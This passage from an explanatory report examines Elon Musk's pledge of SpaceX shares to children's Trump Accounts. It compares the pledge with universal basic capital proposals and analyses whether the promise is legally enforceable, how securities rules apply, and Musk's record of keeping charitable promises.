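| Musk's pledge | Yes | One company | Each child | Usually after five years, or sooner for older children |
| American Equity Fund | No | Large companies and land | Each adult, after the yearly payment | Yes, but not future payments |
| OpenAI's public wealth fund | Partly | Many companies | A national fund | No |
| Sanders's bill | No | The largest AI companies | A national fund | No |
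| Windfall Clause | Yes, until a company signs | Companies that sign | Nobody; it pays out profits | Nothing to sell |
| Alaska Permanent Fund | No | Oil revenue, invested widely | The state | No |

Musk's pledge is a small, philanthropic version of universal basic capital. Trammell and Ho rank plans by how much control they give people over capital, with philanthropy at the bottom and universal basic capital near the top. They know of nobody who proposes relying on philanthropy. Musk does not propose it either, since he wants the federal government to pay people a high income.

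If Musk gave one share to each of 72 million children, together they would own 0.53% of SpaceX's 13.58 billion shares, or about 1% with the company's own gift. Under Musk's Thanksgiving promise of another share every year, the children would need more than nine years to reach the 5% that OpenAI discussed, even if none of them ever sold.

One share could not replace wages. If SpaceX paid $100 billion a year in dividends, each share would receive $7.36. To pay $1,000 per share, the company would have to distribute $13.6 trillion a year, more than 40% of US GDP.

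The strongest political argument for universal basic capital is that it stops a few owners from controlling the economy, but the pledge would leave Musk in control of SpaceX.

### Would people keep their shares?

Many people would sell their shares as soon as they could, and for a family in debt that may be the right choice. But they risk selling cheaply to people who can afford to wait. In 1992 Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for very little. By the end of the decade a small group of businessmen controlled many of the largest companies, partly because of later insider deals.

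The simplest remedy is to forbid sales, but a share that nobody can sell or borrow against is worth only its dividends, and many fast-growing companies pay none. A lasting ban would be hardest on the people who most need the money. The five-year holding rule for Trump Accounts is a compromise that only delays sales.

Altman's plan handles this better because it gives out shares every year. Someone who sold this year's shares would still get more next year, and people born later would get theirs too. Individuals can't sell their part of a common fund, which helps explain why Alaska's has lasted for 50 years. Musk's single share has neither protection, though his promise to give one every year would help if he kept it.

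### Do gifts weaken the case for taxes?

Like Brady, several critics think AI companies are offering a little now to avoid giving more later. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking insurance against regulation. One investor in both companies told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a "political move" to please the administration. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, responded, "JUST. TAX. THEM."

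*OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* adds that a public stake gives voters and the government a reason to protect AI companies' profits. Altman sees this incentive as an advantage. One SpaceX share worth about $130 probably would not change many parents' votes, but a payment of $13,500 a year might.

The gifts may also have made compulsory plans seem more normal. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) says that public ownership of AI now has bipartisan support, and that Altman and Trump "scrambled to compete" after Sanders introduced his bill. That is unfair to Altman, who had proposed a tax paid in shares five years earlier. *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026) reports that Altman also met Sanders in June and offered to work with him on the general idea, though he rejected the 50%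 figure.

A 2.5% tax would require SpaceX to hand over about 340 million shares every year, nearly five times as many as Musk pledged to give once. His gift could reduce tax revenue if he deducts it from his income.

The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower and simpler taxes, opposes special taxes on AI. It argued in Fortune (2026) that taxing computing power or AI output would discourage people from using a valuable technology. It added that AI companies' high share prices do not yet reflect taxable profits, and that the government can tax investors when they sell. The concern about discouraging use is a good one, but it does not apply to a tax on shares. Taxing investors when they sell works poorly for founders like Musk, who can avoid the tax by never selling.

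There may be legal precedent for a tax paid in shares. The LPE Project, which publishes left-leaning legal scholarship, points to a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. Congress would still face lawsuits over taking half of a company, a much larger demand than Maryland's.

### Could politicians misuse a public fund?

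Alaska's politicians have already changed what its fund pays. A formula set the dividend until 2016, when lawmakers facing a budget crisis began choosing the amount themselves. The formula is still in state law, but lawmakers do not have to follow it. Brooks reports that since 2020 they have approved bigger dividends in election years. In 2025 the governor proposed about $3,900 and lawmakers approved $1,000, the smallest ever when adjusted for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

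A fund that owned half of every large AI company would offer far greater temptations. Sanders's bill would give its voting shares to seven commissioners, whom the president would nominate from a list drawn up by Congress. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* raises the concern that so few people would have so much power. The bill allows at most four commissioners from one party and sets conflict-of-interest rules. These limits are useful, but they would not stop a majority from favouring companies that pleased the president.

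The government would also have a conflict of interest. It can delay the release of an AI model it considers dangerous, and a delay would lower the value of its stake.

Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. Public ownership can also pay off financially. Axios reported in July that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the government took a 9.9% stake in August 2025, although other chip stocks had also done well. Schena, who has studied sovereign wealth funds for nearly 20 years, thinks an AI fund could be a start but would need consensus, discipline and strong governance, which he considers scarce in Washington.

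Individual accounts avoid some of these dangers because no commission can spend a child's share or combine its vote with everyone else's to pressure a company. They do not remove politics entirely, since the Treasury decides which donated stocks Trump Accounts can accept. A company that wants its shares in tens of millions of accounts has a reason to stay on good terms with the administration.

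## Can anyone hold Musk to the promise?

Probably no one can hold Musk to the promise until the shares change hands. US courts rarely enforce a promise to make a gift, and neither Musk's posts nor SpaceX's November announcement fits the exceptions well. He would find it harder to back out of a signed agreement with a charity. Securities law punishes executives who mislead investors, but not those who change their minds about a gift. Musk has usually paid when he promised a fixed sum to a named charity, but he has been less reliable with larger and vaguer promises.

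### Why can a donor back out?

In US law, a promise is generally binding only if the person who made it asked for something in return, which lawyers call consideration. If Musk offers a neighbour $130 to mow his lawn and the neighbour mows it, he owes the money. If he promises the neighbour $130 and asks for nothing in return, he can change his mind until he hands it over. Texas, where Musk lives, follows this rule.

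Musk asked children for nothing in October. He may have hoped for good publicity, but a benefit a donor hopes for counts as consideration only if the recipient provides it in exchange for the promise.

Musk advised parents on 6 December to claim their children's accounts, but that probably doesn't make his promise enforceable. Law professors use the example of a rich man who tells a homeless man to walk to a shop around the corner and collect a coat at the rich man's expense. The walk is how the homeless man collects the gift, not something he gives in exchange for it. Claiming an account is similar, since it gives Musk nothing.

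The answer might be different if Musk had asked for something in return. In 2024 his political group, America PAC, offered $1 million a day to voters who signed a petition. Its lawyers later said in court that it had not chosen the winners by chance. In August 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed a woman who had signed the petition to proceed with a lawsuit accusing Musk of misleading people. Unlike the children promised a SpaceX share, she had given something in return, namely her signature and personal details.

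### Do any exceptions fit a post on X?

A promise made on social media can still be legally binding, since courts can treat an electronic message as a signed document. But Musk's October post has other weaknesses.

#### Reliance

A court can enforce a promise even if no one gave or promised anything in return, provided someone reasonably relied on it and would otherwise suffer an injustice. For example, if an uncle promises his niece $20,000 for college, and she gives up a job and enrols because of it, a court could hold him to the promise.

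Few families could show a loss like that over one share. A parent who spent 20 minutes claiming an account still has the account, and one who decided not to put $130 into it kept the money. Texas courts also generally limit the award to what the person lost by relying on the promise, so even a family that won might not get the value of the share.

Millions of families could try to combine their claims in a class action, which would make the case worth a lawyer's time. But each family would have relied on the promise differently, if at all, and courts are often reluctant to decide such claims together.

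#### Charitable pledges

Courts are more willing to enforce pledges to charities than other promises of gifts, because a hospital or college may start building once a donor has promised the money. Courts in a few states, including Iowa, have enforced such pledges even when the charity had not relied on them. Most still look for reliance or consideration, though some require little.

This exception does not fit the October post because Musk named no charity. He promised shares to individual children, including the children of billionaires.

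#### Written promises

Pennsylvania enforces some written promises without consideration, but only if the document includes a statement that the signer intends to be legally bound, and Musk's post had no such statement.

#### Vague terms

A court also has to know what it is enforcing, and neither Musk nor SpaceX has said which accounts count.

The promise of "one share" doesn't fix the value of the gift, because SpaceX could split its stock. It did so five for one in May 2026, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If it did the same again before June 2027, a share worth $132 would become five worth about $26 each, and Musk could keep his promise literally at a fifth of the cost. There is no sign that he plans to, but a properly drafted contract would adjust for a split.

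A merger could cause a similar problem. SpaceX's third-quarter report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), says the company is evaluating a possible combination with Tesla. If a deal replaced SpaceX stock before June, Musk would have to decide what to give instead.

### Did the November announcement make the promise firmer?

SpaceX's November announcement is clearer than Musk's October post, but probably no easier for families to enforce. The company called its gift a "commitment" and specified the class of stock, but it asked for nothing in return and named no charity. It also warned readers "not to place undue reliance" on its forward-looking statements, which would make it hard for families to argue that they had reasonably relied on them.

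In the announcement, Musk agreed to match SpaceX's gift, which creates one new argument for enforcing his promise. Some courts have treated donors' promises as binding when each donor gave because the others had promised to. If SpaceX issues 70 million shares in December and Musk gives none in June, SpaceX could argue that it issued them because of his promise.

Musk controls SpaceX, so the company is unlikely to sue him. A shareholder could try to sue on its behalf. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the stock before bringing such a case. At SpaceX, 3% would cost about $54 billion.

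### What would a signed agreement change?

A signed agreement could make the pledge enforceable, especially if the charity took on duties in return. The charity might agree to hire staff, pay for the transfer and send the shares to the Treasury by a certain date. It could then sue Musk if he backed out, or claim the shares from his estate if he died before June. The estate would be free to ignore the pledge if it were unenforceable.

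Musk knows from his purchase of Twitter that a contract is harder to back out of than a post. In April 2022 he signed an agreement to buy the company for $44 billion. He tried to withdraw in July, Twitter sued, and he completed the purchase in October on the original terms.

An independent charity would have a reason to enforce the agreement, but the Musk Foundation would not, because Musk runs it.

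He also has a tax reason not to make the pledge legally binding if he plans to fulfil it through his own foundation. When a private foundation pays a pledge that its founder legally owes, tax law generally treats the payment as self-dealing and penalises the founder. He could avoid this by keeping the promise unenforceable until the shares reach the children, or by giving the shares to an independent public charity.

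An agreement with the Treasury would let the government sue. Families probably could not, because courts usually assume that members of the public cannot enforce a government contract unless it clearly gives them that right. Whether to sue would therefore be a political decision.

Once Musk gives the shares to a charity, he cannot demand them back. If he gave them specifically for Trump Accounts, the state attorney general could try to stop the charity from using them for something else. If he gave them to his foundation without that restriction, it could spend them on any charitable purpose.

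### What does securities law add?

#### Misleading investors

The main federal rule against securities fraud forbids false or misleading statements that matter to people buying or selling a stock. A promise can violate the rule if the person making it never meant to keep it, but not just because they later changed their mind.

This rule does little for children, since only people who bought or sold the stock can bring private lawsuits under it. Shareholders would also struggle to show that a broken promise had hurt them, because they would avoid dilution of about 0.5% if SpaceX cancelled its gift.

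The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can act without showing that anyone lost money. In August 2018 Musk wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The SEC accused him of misleading investors. He and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, and he stepped down as Tesla's chairman for at least three years. In 2023 a jury cleared him in a separate lawsuit by investors.

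That case shows that his posts can have legal consequences. But the Tesla post claimed he already had funding, while the SpaceX pledge describes something he plans to do. The SEC would need evidence that he had no such plan, and his repeated posts about dates and his lockup suggest he has one.

#### Reporting Musk's gift

Musk has to file a report when he gives stock away, but not when he promises to. Since February 2023, directors, senior executives and large shareholders have had to report gifts of their company's stock on the SEC's Form 4 within two business days. Before that, they could wait until after the end of the financial year.

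The form gives the date and the number of shares but does not have to name the recipient. A filing that showed a gift of 70 million shares would be strong evidence that Musk had parted with them, but it would not prove that any child had received one.

Shotwell has to follow the same rule. Moving her shares into escrow may not have counted as a gift if she could still take them back, but she will have to file a report when she gives up ownership.

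#### Approving and disclosing SpaceX's gift

SpaceX's board has to authorise the new shares. Texas law lets companies give to charity, but it generally requires a company to receive at least the par value of any new share, a nominal amount set in its charter. SpaceX's par value is a tenth of a cent, so it would need to receive $70,000 for 70 million shares. Someone could pay that in cash, or the board could decide that the company was getting a benefit worth at least as much.

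Shareholders probably do not need to vote, because Nasdaq, where SpaceX trades, requires votes only on some large share issues, typically those of 20% or more. Musk controls the company, so a vote would be a formality anyway.

SpaceX also has to consider whether it must register the shares with the SEC. A true gift generally doesn't require registration because it is not a sale. In 1999, however, the SEC took action against companies that gave "free" stock to people who signed up on their websites, because the sign-ups were valuable to the companies. SpaceX is in a safer position, since parents give their details to the Treasury's app. Unregistered shares can still carry resale limits at first, which might be a problem because the Treasury wants readily tradable stock.

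SpaceX's third-quarter report lists the plans and forecasts its legal warnings cover, and the list does not include a gift of shares. This is unsurprising because SpaceX did not commit any shares until late November. The next regular report is the annual one, due by the end of March 2027.

If the company's shares go out in December, that report should show a large expense. Companies normally record donated stock at its market value, which would be about $9.2 billion for 70 million shares at $132. The gift would use none of the $51 billion in cash that SpaceX held at the end of September.

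### Has Musk kept promises like this before?

| Year | What Musk promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | At least half his wealth, through the Giving Pledge | He has until his death, or can leave the money in his will |
| 2018 | To fix the water in contaminated homes in Flint, Michigan | His foundation paid $480,350 for filtered water in the city's schools |
| 2019 | $1 million to plant trees | Paid |
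| 2021 | $100 million for a carbon removal prize | His foundation funded the prize, and XPRIZE announced the winners in 2025 |
| 2021 | $50 million to St. Jude Children's Research Hospital | Paid |
| 2021 | About $6 billion to fight hunger, on conditions | The World Food Programme did not get it |

Musk kept the three promises that named a fixed sum and a clear recipient or purpose. The Flint promise was open-ended, since nobody knew how many homes would qualify. The New York Times considered it broken, according to Fortune (2024), though Flint's schools did benefit.

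#### The World Food Programme

In October 2021 David Beasley, then head of the UN World Food Programme (WFP), said that $6 billion from billionaires, about 2% of Musk's wealth, could help 42 million people on the brink of famine. Musk replied on Twitter that if the WFP could describe exactly how $6 billion would solve world hunger, "I will sell Tesla stock right now and do it." He also wanted the accounts to be public.

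In November, the WFP published a plan to spend $6.6 billion over a year on food, cash and vouchers for 42 million people in 43 countries. Musk could fairly answer that this would relieve hunger but not solve it, and Beasley had said that it would not end the problem for good. Musk did not clearly break his word, because he had set a condition the WFP could hardly meet.

Later that month he gave about 5 million Tesla shares, worth $5.7 billion, to charity. The public found out in February 2022 from an SEC filing, which did not name the recipient. Some people wondered whether the shares had gone to the WFP, but tax records later showed that they went to the Musk Foundation.

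That gift is a reason for caution about the SpaceX pledge. It made Musk the second-biggest US donor of 2021, according to International Business Times, although most of the money had not yet reached anyone outside his foundation. He also made it in a year when he had an exceptionally large income to deduct it from.

#### How much does his foundation pay out?

A private foundation that misses its 5% minimum payout gets an extra year to make up the shortfall. In early 2024 Fortune reported that Musk's foundation appeared to be $193 million short, among the worst cases in the country. The foundation gave away about $160 million in 2022 and $237 million in 2023, when its shortfall grew to $421 million. Together, those amounts were about 7% of the $5.7 billion it received in 2021.

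Musk's foundation made its largest payment of 2023, $137 million, to a nonprofit run by his aides that was setting up a school in Texas. Such a gift is legal and can still do good, but Musk kept more influence over the money than he would have with an unconnected charity.

The SpaceX plan should work differently. If the foundation sends 70 million shares directly to the Treasury, the gift would far exceed the foundation's minimum payout for the year. If it keeps the shares, Musk gets his tax deduction and children get nothing yet.

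#### The biggest promises

Musk was worth $2 billion when he signed the Giving Pledge, according to International Business Times. Half of his $904 billion fortune in October 2026 would be $452 billion.

In 2018 Musk wrote that he sold about $100 million of Tesla stock for charity every few years and planned much larger payments in about 20 years. He has since given more than that, mainly to his foundation.

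In July 2026 the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that Musk, since he expects money to stop mattering, pledge his whole fortune to charity by 2036. Acemoglu also wanted an impartial body to approve the charities. Musk answered, "I am actually going to do something along these lines!" Fortune (2026) reported that he did not elaborate. The October pledge came less than three months later and may be part of what he had in mind, but it covers only about 1% of his wealth.

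#### What does the record suggest about the shares?

The SpaceX pledge now has several features of the promises Musk kept. It specifies one share per child, a delivery route and a month. But at about $9 billion, it is more than 90 times the size of the carbon removal prize, the largest of those promises.

He also has more to lose by breaking this promise. Tens of millions of families would know that their share had not arrived, and the president has publicly welcomed the gift. The federal government buys launches from SpaceX and licenses its flights, so Musk has good reason not to embarrass the administration. That pressure probably protects children better than contract law does, though it depends on Musk and Trump staying on good terms.

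### What would show that the gift is going ahead?

These signs would show real progress, roughly in the order they should appear:

- A charity says publicly that it has agreed to handle the shares. An independent charity would be more reassuring than the Musk Foundation.
- The Treasury says that it has approved the stock and names the class of children who will get it. The notice should also reveal whether unclaimed accounts count.
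- SpaceX's shares appear in children's accounts. Musk's latest estimate points to the middle of December. A short delay would mean little unless it ran past 31 December, the cut-off for children born in 2009.
- SpaceX reports how many shares it issued for the gift. The notes in the annual report will be a better guide than the total on its cover, which also changes for other reasons.
- Musk files a Form 4. If he gave the shares on Monday 14 June 2027, just after his lockup should end, he would have to report it by Wednesday 16 June.
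- Musk's shares appear in the accounts. A filing without this step could mean that they are sitting in his foundation, as the Tesla shares did.

SpaceX's gift will be an early test of the route, but its arrival would not prove that Musk will give his own shares. If June ends without a Form 4 or a new date, families will have reason to start doubting that his share is coming.
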